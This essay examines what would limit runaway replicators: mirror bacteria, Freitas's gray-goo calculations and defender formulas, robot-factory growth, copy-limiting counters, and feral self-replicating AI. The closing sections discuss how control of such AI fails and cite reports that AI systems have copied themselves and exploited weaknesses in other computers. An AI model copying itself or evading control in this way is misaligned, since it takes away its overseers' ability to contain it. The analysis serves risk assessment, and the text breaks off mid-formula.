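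In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness. Its parts would still fit each other, so in a flask of achiral or mirror-image food it would grow exactly like the natural bacterium it was modelled on. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, judged that people were at least a decade from being able to make one. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, think people could plausibly do so within the next few decades.

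### The warning of 2024

Thirty-eight researchers, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Most had doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger, but the group concluded that nobody should make any unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

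They argue that existing viruses could not multiply in a mirror cell, because a virus needs the cell to read its genes and a mirror cell could not. Single-celled grazers would have difficulty too, because many find bacteria by following chemical signals and all digest their prey with enzymes. Most of the antibiotics that microbes use against each other would also fail.

Immune systems recognise bacteria mainly by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly enter healthy animals through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might survive and multiply instead, even without the toxins and other special adaptations of natural pathogens. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resisted the cutting immune cells must do before they can display fragments of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely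 effect to two inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system and kill at least 40 percent of patients despite aggressive treatment. They expect mirror bacteria to evade more defences than either disorder removes. But some defences don't depend on handedness, including the reactive oxygen immune cells use against microbes they have swallowed, and nobody knows how well these would work alone.

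Mirror bacteria could get nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur from achiral ions, so carbon would probably limit their growth. They could not use most natural sugars, but fatty acids and several other common carbon compounds are achiral. *Escherichia coli* can live on as little as 20 micrograms of a suitable carbon source per litre. Adamala and colleagues say that soil, water and animal bodies often contain enough achiral food for common bacteria to grow.

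They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. It would not have to divide fast to do this, as long as it died more slowly than it divided. Suppose natural bacteria in a pond divide and die at the same rate, 1.0 per day, with viruses causing 0.3 per day of the deaths, grazers 0.5 and everything else 0.2. Suppose also that mirror bacteria divide only half as fast because they have less to eat.

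| What kills the mirror bacteria | Deaths per day | Growth rate per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that kills natural bacteria | 1.0 | −0.5 | Halves every 1.4 days |
| Everything except viruses | 0.7 | −0.2 | Halves every 3.5 days |
| Grazers at half strength, and other causes | 0.45 | 0.05 | Doubles every 14 days |
| Other causes only | 0.2 | 0.3 | Doubles every 2.3 days |

These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on the grazers. In this pond, escaping viruses alone would not be enough.

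### Competition for food

The main counter-argument comes from Ricard Solé's group in Barcelona. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) models natural and mirror microbes competing for three classes of nutrient. Both kinds of microbe use achiral nutrients equally well. Natural microbes produce and recycle natural-handed nutrients, which mirror microbes can use only partly or not at all. Mirror-handed nutrients would suit mirror microbes best, but natural life makes only traces of them.

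Suppose a few mirror cells arrive in an established community. The residents have already used up nutrients until their births only just balance their deaths. The newcomers do as well as the residents on achiral nutrients, worse on natural-handed ones, and gain almost nothing from the mirror-handed ones. If they die at the same rate as the residents, their numbers must fall. They can increase only if

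δ_N − δ_M > Δ

where δ_N is the death rate of the natural microbes, δ_M is that of the mirror microbes, and Δ is the growth the mirror microbes lose because they use natural-handed nutrients poorly. In the last row of the table, the death rates differ by 0.8 per day and Δ is 0.5, so the mirror bacteria grow at 0.3.

In one of the paper's models, a closed system that recycles all its nutrients, the condition becomes

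δ_M/δ_N < λ + e(1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of the natural microbes' growth that comes from achiral nutrients, and e is how well mirror microbes use natural-handed nutrients compared with natural microbes. The paper's example sets λ at 0.1 and e at 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.55, so mirror microbes can invade only if their death rate is more than 45 percent lower. If they couldn't use natural-handed nutrients at all, their death rate would have to be more than 90 percent lower. A large release can succeed in this model even without a lower death rate, because it brings a supply of mirror-handed nutrients. This is similar to a strong Allee effect.

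An experiment with natural bacteria supports the idea that mirror bacteria would grow slowly. A natural bacterium fed mirror-image nutrients faces the same mismatch as a mirror bacterium fed natural ones, so researchers can study the problem safely. A sceptic's slides on the US National Academies website show that the soil bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi* grew far worse on mirror-image sugar and amino acids than on the natural forms. The sceptic calls this example extreme but suggests that mirror nutrients generally slow growth a great deal. However, Cooper and Sweere point out that natural bacteria have evolved in the laboratory to feed on mirror-image amino acids. Mirror bacteria might likewise adapt to natural food, which would surround them from the start.

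A self-copying machine that fed on rock and sunlight would face much less of this competition, because living things leave most rock and sunlight unused.

### The reply of July 2026

Six of the technical report's authors replied in Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*. They welcomed the paper's models but argued that it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Their central objection is that natural and mirror microbes have the same death rate in several of the main models. An invader that gets less food and dies just as often will lose, but the concern is that mirror bacteria would die less often.

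When Pla-Mauri and colleagues added a predator that ate only natural microbes, the mirror form could invade. Ecologists have known since the 1970s that a predator can help one species by eating its competitor, and "kill the winner" depends on the same effect. Pla-Mauri and colleagues played down this result, saying that it applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or places with unusually strong predation. Agashe and colleagues reply that viruses, grazers, rival microbes and immune systems often cause most microbial deaths in surface waters, fertile soils and animal bodies.

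Pla-Mauri and colleagues base their view of normal predation on laboratory measurements of single-celled predators feeding on algae. They divided each predator's attack rate by its prey's maximum growth rate and got a median of 0.028. They consider anything above 0.1 unusually strong, and expect predation to be even weaker in the wild, where prey have more places to hide. But at least a quarter of their measurements exceeded 0.1. The attack rate is also per predator, so it can't show what share of deaths predators cause without a count of the predators, and it leaves out deaths from viruses. Agashe and colleagues have the stronger argument, although neither side has measured how much less often mirror cells would die.

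They also criticise the paper for leaving two important models to its supplement. One shows that mirror microbes could invade under a wide range of conditions if antibiotics from other microbes killed only natural cells. The other concerns microbes that make their own organic molecules from carbon dioxide, as algae do, and so need no chiral food. In that model, the form with the higher ratio of nutrient uptake to death rate wins. A mirror microbe that took up the limiting nutrient 70 percent as fast as its natural rival would win if its death rate were less than 70 percent of the rival's.

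Agashe and colleagues add that people could engineer mirror bacteria to use natural-handed food, which would remove much of their disadvantage. Infected animals could also keep bringing mirror bacteria back to places where the bacteria would otherwise die out.

The paper also made two broader arguments. The first was that if mirror-image life could coexist with natural life, we might expect to have found some already. Agashe and colleagues call this weak evidence, because natural life had no evolutionary route to a mirror form. The second was that diverse communities resist invaders. Agashe and colleagues accept that diversity can help but note that invasions are still common in the species-rich tropics.

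The abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* was softened before this comment appeared. In May 2026 it concluded that the widespread establishment of mirror organisms was "highly unlikely". By the end of June, that sentence had been removed, and the revised abstract said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations". According to Agashe and colleagues, the main text still repeatedly described the barriers as strong.

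Pla-Mauri and colleagues also estimate that macrophages, immune cells that swallow microbes, remove natural bacteria 87 times as fast as needed to stop a small infection. If that is right, macrophages could be almost 87 times less effective against mirror bacteria and still stop a few of them from multiplying. But the estimate is based on the fluid in a mouse's abdomen, and the figures imply that an average bacterium there lasts about a minute, which may not be true of other tissues. The estimate also counts a bacterium as removed once a macrophage swallows it, and a mirror cell might survive that.

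### Whether predators could eat mirror bacteria

Many grazers would probably swallow mirror bacteria. According to the sceptic's slides, ciliates filter food through a funnel that doesn't discriminate, and choanoflagellates, another group of predators, probably don't depend on handedness either. Some grazers also have enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls, which contain both left- and right-handed amino acids.

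A grazer would get some nutrition from eating mirror bacteria. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, a forum post, argues that the grazer could use their fats, which are largely achiral, and that enzymes that convert one form of amino acid into the other are already widespread. But the post still predicts that mirror organisms would keep a large competitive advantage.

Cooper and Sweere think some grazers could also evolve to digest mirror food. They expect this to happen late, because the ability is of little use until mirror bacteria are common. By then the bacteria might have spread widely.

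However, a grazer could limit mirror bacteria without digesting them well, provided it killed those it swallowed. It could live on natural bacteria and kill mirror ones along the way, so its numbers wouldn't fall when mirror bacteria were rare. It could therefore act early, unlike an enemy that has to multiply on the invader first. If the grazer expelled the mirror cells alive, it would hardly limit them. There is some reason to expect mirror cells to be durable, since a strand of mirror-image DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while natural DNA lasted a day. But a whole cell can still die of drought or heat, whose effects depend little on handedness.

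### Mirror viruses and other countermeasures

People could try to control mirror bacteria by making mirror viruses that infect them. Such viruses are very unlikely to evolve by themselves. Australian scientists used a disease from wild relatives of the rabbit against rabbits, but mirror bacteria would have no wild relatives. The technical report, as quoted by Hanks in *The Debrief*, concluded that mirror viruses could reduce the bacteria's maximum numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

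Part of the reason is that viruses decline as their host becomes scarce, so they usually hold its numbers down without eradicating it, as in the earlier example of a marine bacterium. Cooper and Sweere note that a specialised enemy can wipe out its prey locally if the prey population is small or patchy, or if the enemy has other food. But mirror viruses could not live on natural bacteria, and mirror bacteria that survived elsewhere could recolonise the cleared area. Mirror bacteria could also evolve resistance to the viruses, as natural bacteria often do.

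Adamala and colleagues think the main difficulty with countermeasures is scale, because people would have to spread them through soils and oceans worldwide while the bacteria kept evolving. Some existing antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria in patients. Pla-Mauri and colleagues point out that using them in the environment might make the problem worse, because an antibiotic that also kills natural microbes would remove the competitors that limit the mirror bacteria's growth.

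Designers could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, like the "vitamin" proposed for self-copying machines. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would make an accidental escape less dangerous. But the bacteria might evolve to do without the nutrient, and someone could deliberately remove the dependence.

### What scientific bodies recommend

The US National Academies have not endorsed either side. They held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to support discussion of the risks. Their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the discussion. Participants' views on the threat varied, and one point they raised was that much of the evidence needed to assess it is lacking. Their open questions included whether natural predators would eat mirror organisms and how mirror and natural organisms would compete for nutrients.

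*Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, takes a firmer position. It says that mirror organisms could be catastrophic for humanity in some scenarios, and calls for countries to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make such an organism. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations on where those limits could be set.

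Almost nobody proposes to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which can't copy themselves and may make long-lasting medicines. The dispute is about how close research should be allowed to get to a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want to rule out several of the later steps now, while the sceptic argues in the slides for much more research before anyone considers a moratorium. A draft report from UNESCO's bioethics committee has already proposed an international moratorium on creating mirror cells, but the legal scholar Alta Charo told the workshop that nobody would have the means to enforce it.

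## Calculated limits for machines that copy themselves

Researchers have no working machine replicator to study, so they have to calculate its limits. In 2000 Freitas did this for the kind of microscopic robot Drexler warned about in 1986, which would turn living matter into copies of itself. Later estimates cover ordinary robots and factories, which would multiply more slowly but need much less new technology.

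### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas assumes a machine of about 70 million atoms with two arms and a simple computer. If each arm places a million atoms a second, placing all 70 million takes 35 seconds, and he puts the minimum replication time at about 100 seconds. The machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, roughly as much as the smallest cell that could live on its own.

Carbon sets the final mass. By Freitas's estimate, all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23 percent of that is carbon. Machines made mostly of carbon could therefore reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. If τ is the replication time, their mass after a time t is

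M(t) = M(0)e^(t/τ)

The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is 76. Converting the biosphere therefore takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds.

The equation assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished. If only complete machines can work, the mass doubles once per replication time, and the conversion takes 109 doublings.

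| Replication time | Time to convert the biosphere |
|---|---|
| 1 second (probably unachievable, according to Freitas) | 76 seconds |
| 100 seconds, if parts work at once | 2.1 hours |
| 100 seconds, if only complete machines work | 3.0 hours |
| 1,000 seconds, if parts work at once | 21 hours |

The same arithmetic can be applied to bacteria. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the shortest doubling time of a bacterium at about 500 seconds. A typical bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so at that rate its descendants would weigh 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg after 14 hours. This has never happened, because bacteria run out of food or meet some other check first. Unlike bacteria, Freitas's machines would be able to digest any living matter, but his 7,600 seconds is still a minimum rather than a forecast.

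Distance would also slow the machines down. Freitas estimates that machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place. By his formula, they could finish in 7,600 seconds only if somebody released them at roughly 90,000 evenly spaced sites.

### Scarce elements, shade, heat and regrowth

Freitas's machines would probably run short of sulphur, much as algae in some parts of the ocean run short of iron. The designs he examined contain up to 8 percent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 percent in the human body, which he uses to represent living matter. To get enough sulphur, a machine might therefore have to process about 41 times its own weight in living matter, and copying could take up to 41 times as long. The conversion would then take 3.6 days instead of two hours.

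This shortage would also reduce the final number of machines, because the sulphur in all living things is enough for only about a tenth of the machine mass that the carbon allows. But the lower limit would save very little life, since the machines would have to take apart all living matter to get the sulphur. Designs that needed less sulphur would avoid much of the delay.

Dense algal blooms slow their own growth because cells near the surface block the light from those below. Freitas finds the same effect in hypothetical solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He thinks they would be very difficult to make, but if they worked, machines with a radius of 275 nanometres could copy themselves in about 2,750 seconds. Their number would grow exponentially until their combined shadow covered the Earth. They would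 then share a fixed supply of sunlight, so their number would grow linearly, and they would use up the remaining carbon in the air in about 72 days.

After two days, a single machine would have enough descendants to block the sunlight, so self-shading would end the exponential growth only once the sky was dark. Freitas says current instruments could detect a 1 percent loss of sunlight. The machines would then need to multiply only 100-fold to block the rest, which takes 2,750 × ln(100) seconds, or three and a half hours. He suggests that better dust monitors might detect them at a hundred-millionth of the density that blocks the sun, which would still give only about 14 hours' warning.

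Waste heat would limit the machines much as alcohol limits yeast, because machines that worked too fast would burn their own food. Freitas assumes they release 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram they build. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth's surface by only 4°C, which he considers close to the threshold for immediate detection, the conversion would take about 20 months. In his table, that is roughly the time for the last doubling alone, and by his rule the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as long. If the average surface temperature could rise to 27°C, that phase would take about seven months.

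Plants would also grow back, as the lichen on St. Matthew Island has been doing very slowly. Carbon dioxide would build up in the air because fewer plants would be absorbing it, and this might help the remaining plants grow faster, although experimental results are mixed. Freitas estimates that regrowth could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter a year. Machines that consumed less than regrowth replaced could continue indefinitely without reducing the total. Machines that converted all living matter in 20 months would consume an average of 60 percent a year, at least six times what regrowth could replace.

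Machines made of silicon, aluminium and other common elements in rock would not need living matter. Rock contains little usable energy, so they would depend on sunlight. Freitas calculates that if they covered all the land and used the light with 30 percent efficiency, they could build 60 million kg of new machines a second. At that rate, they would match the mass of all life in about 2.6 years, after converting roughly the top centimetre of the land, though plants would have lost their light long before then.

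### Defenders that do not copy themselves

Freitas thinks the most important limit is people's readiness to stop the machines. He proposes defenders that destroy replicators but can't copy themselves, so they couldn't get out of control. They can stop a population of replicators from growing if

M_D ≥ (t_D/τ) × M_R

M_D is the total mass of the defenders, and M_R is the total mass of the replicators. t_D is the time one defender takes to find and destroy one replicator, and τ is again the replication time. The formula assumes that a defender has the same mass as a replicator.

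Suppose there are 1,000 kg of replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds, and a defender needs 10 seconds to find and destroy one. The defenders must then weigh at least 100 kg in total. If they were deployed ten minutes late, the replicators would have multiplied about 400-fold, and stopping them would take 40 tonnes of defenders.

A fixed stock of defenders, like predators with a limited appetite, creates a strong Allee effect, meaning that a population shrinks if it is below a certain size. With 100 kg of defenders, 990 kg of replicators would disappear within eight minutes, but 1,010 kg would grow to about 82 tonnes in 15 minutes.

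The last replicators would also be harder to find, like the last goats on an island. If only 100 kg of replicators remained and each took 100 seconds to find and destroy, then by the formula, destroying them would still take 100 kg of defenders. People therefore couldn't withdraw many defenders as the replicators became rare.

Freitas gives the defenders three advantages while the replicators are still multiplying:

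- **Preparation.** People can build large numbers of defenders in advance and station them where they may need them.
- **Efficiency.** Replicators have to copy themselves and avoid destruction at the same time, while defenders only have to attack.
- **Leverage.** It usually takes less material, energy and time to disable a complex machine than to build one.

Someone could also design replicators to multiply secretly, then stop copying themselves and destroy living things directly. Freitas says only preparation would remain fully effective after that switch. The replicators would no longer spend effort on copying, and they too would benefit because it is easier to destroy than to build.

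### Finney's criticisms

Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, careful monitoring could detect the machines early enough for an effective defence. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but found this conclusion much less convincing. He pointed out that the 20-month figure applies only to replicators that limit their heat to avoid detection. He thought this absurd, because people would notice the loss of a city even if the replicators gave off little heat.

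The seven-month figure depends on how much heat the machines release per kilogram. Finney noted that 100 megajoules would make them less efficient than plants, for which Freitas gives a figure of 38 megajoules. At 10 megajoules, the time would fall from seven months to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. At that level, the last doubling in Freitas's table takes about 17 minutes if the Earth's surface stays just below the boiling point of water.

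Finney also objected that detecting replicators is easier than destroying them. One of Freitas's examples uses 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. The replicators in the paper were crude, so people might be able to make them long before the monitors.

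Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney in the same online discussion. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, strongly disagreed, arguing that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. Finney has the stronger argument, because better sensors would not provide machines to destroy what they found, and Freitas's formula applies only if those defenders already exist.

Detecting replicators while their total mass is small may not leave much time either. Freitas calculates that replicators on the seabed would warm the water detectably before they had used a billionth of the carbon available there. If they kept growing exponentially at his assumed replication time of 1,000 seconds, they could multiply a billionfold in less than six hours.

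Freitas proposed stopping the airborne machines by launching 88 kg of defenders from each of a million sites. The defenders would pull a fine net down through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Finney doubted this would work, because people would have to start again if the net missed any machines. At Freitas's growth rate, the descendants of one surviving machine could darken the sky again in two days.

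As well as defenders, Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. The moratorium could work even if Finney is right about the defenders.

### Factories that build factories

Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, using today's physical technology with AI directing the work. One of its methods uses figures for American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about half as much value as its equipment and buildings were worth. If all of that value went into new equipment and buildings, the total stock would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to a year or less.

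Its other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. Forethought lengthens this to about a year, mainly because the robots would need new factories and building them quickly is expensive.

Binder reaches a similar figure from US government records of what each industry buys from the others. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

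People still build most of each robot. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Output of industrial robot arms, a much older product, was doubling only every eight years. The first humanoid part to run short would probably be the reducer, a gear unit that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is five doublings above the 2025 output. But manufacturers can build more reducer plants, so this limit would probably rise.

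Forethought expects growth to accelerate because robots become cheaper to make as production increases. It estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. It also calculates a carrying capacity of 100 trillion robots, each using 100 watts, if they run on 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number takes 30 doublings. The table shows how long this would take if the first doubling takes a year.

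| Doublings in number before the growth rate doubles | Time to reach 100 trillion robots | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The growth rate never changes | 30 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 9.8 years | 11 days |
| 3 | 6.0 years | 17 hours |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 0.06 seconds |

The last row is absurd, so the trend can't continue that far in every case. Forethought therefore uses animals to estimate a maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

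The rat analogy uses growth rates from conditions with plenty of food and few enemies. Wild rat populations rarely grow that fast for long. Forethought sets resource constraints aside "for simplicity" when it describes how the growth rate changes, and it bases its carrying capacity on energy alone. Rats also eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would have to mine and refine their materials. The comparison shows that organisms as complex as rats can double their numbers in weeks, but not that a whole industry could do the same, or how long such growth could last.

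Energy sets a firmer limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels therefore can't double in less than 0.693 × 10 days, or about seven days. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce the energy used to make them.

Binder examines how short the doubling time could become in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He designs a very light solar power system that lasts only one year and uses some technology not yet produced at scale. Even with factories and transport delays included, energy would allow a doubling every ten days to a month. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might slow growth further. An earlier part of the series gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling for an economy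 that keeps to current or past production methods.

Materials would become scarce later. At 100 terawatts, several times the world's present power use, Binder's system would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and he thinks panels without caesium should be possible. The first part of the series estimates that having to mine poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly, lowering a rate of 0.79 per year by about 0.02.

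### A built-in limit on copying

A designer could also build a limit into the machines themselves. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes this for machines that would copy themselves using materials on the Moon. Ellery bases the limit on the telomere, a protective cap on the end of a chromosome. In most human cells, telomeres shorten at each division, and the cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions.

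Ellery's machines would carry a row of blank memory cells. Before each round of copying, a machine would physically remove one cell from its row and give its offspring the same shortened row. The machines would stop copying when no cells were left. If each machine makes two copies per generation, the population triples every time, and 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines (3¹³). Unlike shade or heat, this check would stop growth at a number people had chosen in advance.

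Cancer shows how such a counter can fail. The cells of 85 to 90 percent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so they can keep dividing. Most other tumours maintain their telomeres differently. Ellery warns that his machines could fail similarly. Making two copies per generation requires a second counter, and if that one malfunctioned, a machine could keep copying itself without limit.

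A single broken counter could defeat the limit, because the machines with working counters would stop while the faulty one and its descendants kept multiplying. If each copying had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the counter, a population of 1.6 million would have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one faulty machine.

Ellery therefore recommends several layers of protection. These could include error-correcting codes that keep the machines' instructions from changing, and control over supplies that the machines can't make themselves. He also suggests a stored computer virus that would disable a machine if it started a third copy in one generation. But someone could deliberately remove these safeguards, as with mirror bacteria. Human cells also have several defences against uncontrolled division, but cancer still causes about 30 percent of deaths in developed countries.

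## What the cases share and whether it carries over to machines

The table compares populations whose growth people observed. It leaves out smallpox and the rats of South Georgia, whose rapid growth had ended long before anyone tried to eradicate them. "Time to the check" is the time from the start of growth until growth stopped or reversed.

| Case | Doubling time | What stopped growth | Time to the check | Damage before it | Later state |
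|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast in a flask | 1.3 hours | Probably alcohol, its own waste | 18 hours | None outside the flask | Stopped growing |
| *E. huxleyi* in Norwegian enclosures | Under 2 days | Nitrate shortage, then viruses | About 17 days | Nitrate used up | Collapsed, with some survivors |
| *Karenia* off South Australia | Unknown | Uncertain | About a year | Deaths among over 770 kinds of animal | Persistent at low levels |
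| Reindeer on St. Matthew | 2.5 years | Starvation, from overgrazing and snow | 19 years | Most of the winter lichen | Gone |
| Rabbits in Australia | 5–6 months at first | Food and drought, later viruses | 91 years to the first virus | Pasture across most of the continent | Persistent |
| Desert locusts from 2018 | 3 weeks | Drought and insecticide | Over 3 years | Swarms in 23 countries | Recurring |
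| COVID-19, first waves in Europe | 3 days | People reducing contact | Weeks | About 3–5% of people infected | Persistent |
| Zika in Salvador | Roughly 2–3 weeks | Mostly immunity | About a year | Over half the city infected | Persistent in the region |
| Screwworm in the US, 2026 | 19 days in autumn | Nothing yet | Not yet reached | 139 cases by mid-November | Still growing |
| Mussels in Darwin | Unknown | Bleach and copper sulphate | Under 6 months | One marina | Gone |
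| Code Red | 26 minutes | Few vulnerable machines left | 14 hours | 359,000 machines infected | Recurred within weeks |
| Slammer | 6–9 seconds | Few vulnerable machines left | 10 minutes | Over 90% of vulnerable machines | Persistent for years |
| Conficker | Unknown | Few vulnerable machines left | 2 years | Millions of machines infected | Persistent for years |

Most of these populations stopped growing only after they had used up or taken over most of what was within their reach. People stopped the growth much earlier in Darwin's marina and in Europe's first COVID-19 waves. The table isn't a fair sample, though, because outbreaks become well known when early checks fail, while most introduced species die out or stay rare and attract little study.

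Records like these support an argument that something would also stop a self-replicating machine. The argument holds only if fast growth has always ended, the same causes would act on machines, and they would act before the machines did decisive harm. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues this way about "feral" AI, which would copy itself without human supervision. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

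### Two replicators that changed the planet

The claim that fast growth always ends is true, but it leaves room for enormous changes before growth ends, or even afterwards.

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, releasing oxygen as waste. At first, dissolved iron and volcanic gases used up most of this oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation. They can date the change because sulphur in older rocks has a pattern of isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen. Oxygen is toxic to many microbes that evolved without it. It may also have removed methane that was keeping the Earth warm, and some geologists think this helped start a series of ice ages. Nobody knows how many species died, because microbes leave few fossils.

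Ordinary checks did limit the number of cyanobacteria. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant kind today, divides about once a day, and Pedro Flombaum and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the ocean holds about 3 × 10²⁷ of its cells. A single cell dividing daily could produce that many descendants in three months, so something must hold the population back nearly all the time. But the checks on ancient cyanobacteria didn't stop their oxygen from accumulating, because even a population of constant size keeps producing waste. A machine population could likewise keep changing the atmosphere long after it stopped growing.

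Humans have repeatedly raised their own carrying capacity. The world's population reached one billion around 1800, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. The first doubling took more than 120 years, and the next two took less than 50 each. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that the growth rate had risen as the population grew, the opposite of what the logistic equation assumes. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

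Much of the growth happened because people found ways around shortages. A lack of usable nitrogen limits the growth of many crops, and in the early twentieth century chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser was feeding nearly half of the world's people.

Human population growth has slowed from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 percent, mainly because people have chosen to have fewer children. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion. Other species did not impose this limit, and human growth has already harmed many of them. People, their livestock and their pets now make up the vast majority of the mass of mammals and birds, according to Resilience's *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026).

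Boudry accepts that humans are an exception to his rule, since early hunters drove several large mammals to extinction. But he argues that those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI working for people. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* summarises the opposite worry, that humans control the fate of other animals mainly because of their superior intelligence, so an AI that surpassed humans could control theirs. The human case therefore supports Boudry only if the obedient AI is strong enough and stays obedient.

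The historical record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a replicator that killed everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in 2010 and called it an "anthropic shadow". This effect makes the absence of such a disaster weaker evidence of safety than it seems, although the record is still informative about smaller disasters.

### Which checks would act on machines

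The number of machines that could be built before resources ran short would depend on their design. Forethought estimates a limit of 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. A limit that high would stop the growth too late to protect anyone. Waste heat would also limit growth, but machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and crops.

A replicator might do little harm if it used resources that nobody else needed. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) allows that an invasive species from another planet might occupy a niche that no life on Earth uses. Machines confined to the Moon could be harmless in this way. Factories on Earth would need land, metals and electricity, which people need too. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* similarly argues that an efficient self-copying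 AI system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival.

Self-replicating machines would have no natural enemies unless people built equivalents. Freitas and Merkle argue that every defence people have developed against harmful organisms has a mechanical counterpart that should work at least as well if people plan ahead. They compare the future response to firefighting, which ranges from a kitchen extinguisher to fleets of aircraft for a forest fire. But firefighters have had many fires to practise on, and fires can't learn to avoid them. The computer scientist Bill Joy also objected that a shield of defensive nanomachines would itself be "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

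Host resistance would not limit machines that fed on rock or scrap metal, but designers could build in another limit. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, a machine doesn't hold its own instructions and can copy itself only while it receives them from a transmitter. Switching off the transmitter would stop growth at any population size. But the architecture offers protection only if every builder adopts it, and it would fail if a hostile AI controlled the transmitter.

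Control can also produce replicators that are harder to control. Suppose 100 of a million copies can resist a countermeasure, and each round destroys 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 10 percent of the resistant ones. If none multiply in the meantime, three rounds leave only 74 copies, but 73 of them are resistant, so the next round would destroy only about eight.

In a 2026 paper on AI that can evolve, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that any imperfect control will favour whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. AI could also change faster than bacteria do, because it could improve itself by design rather than through chance mutations. The warning applies less to machines that copy their instructions exactly and can't redesign themselves. Freitas and Merkle suggest encrypting the instructions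 so that any copying error would scramble them, leaving no working mutants.

Boudry's best evidence is the history of malicious software. In a comment on his essay, he calls computer viruses and worms a decades-long natural experiment with self-spreading programs, none of which has taken over the internet. He also writes in the essay that defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. This is true, but the Slammer worm reached almost every computer it could infect before anybody responded. The others escaped mostly because they didn't have the weakness it exploited. An AI that could find new weaknesses as it spread could infect many more computers.

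In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks that stage is further off, but agrees that self-replicating AI agents in the wild should probably be illegal.

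### How much time detection would leave

Suppose people notice a replicator when it has reached a fraction f of its final size. If its doubling time T stays the same, the time left before it reaches its final size is

T × log₂(1/f)

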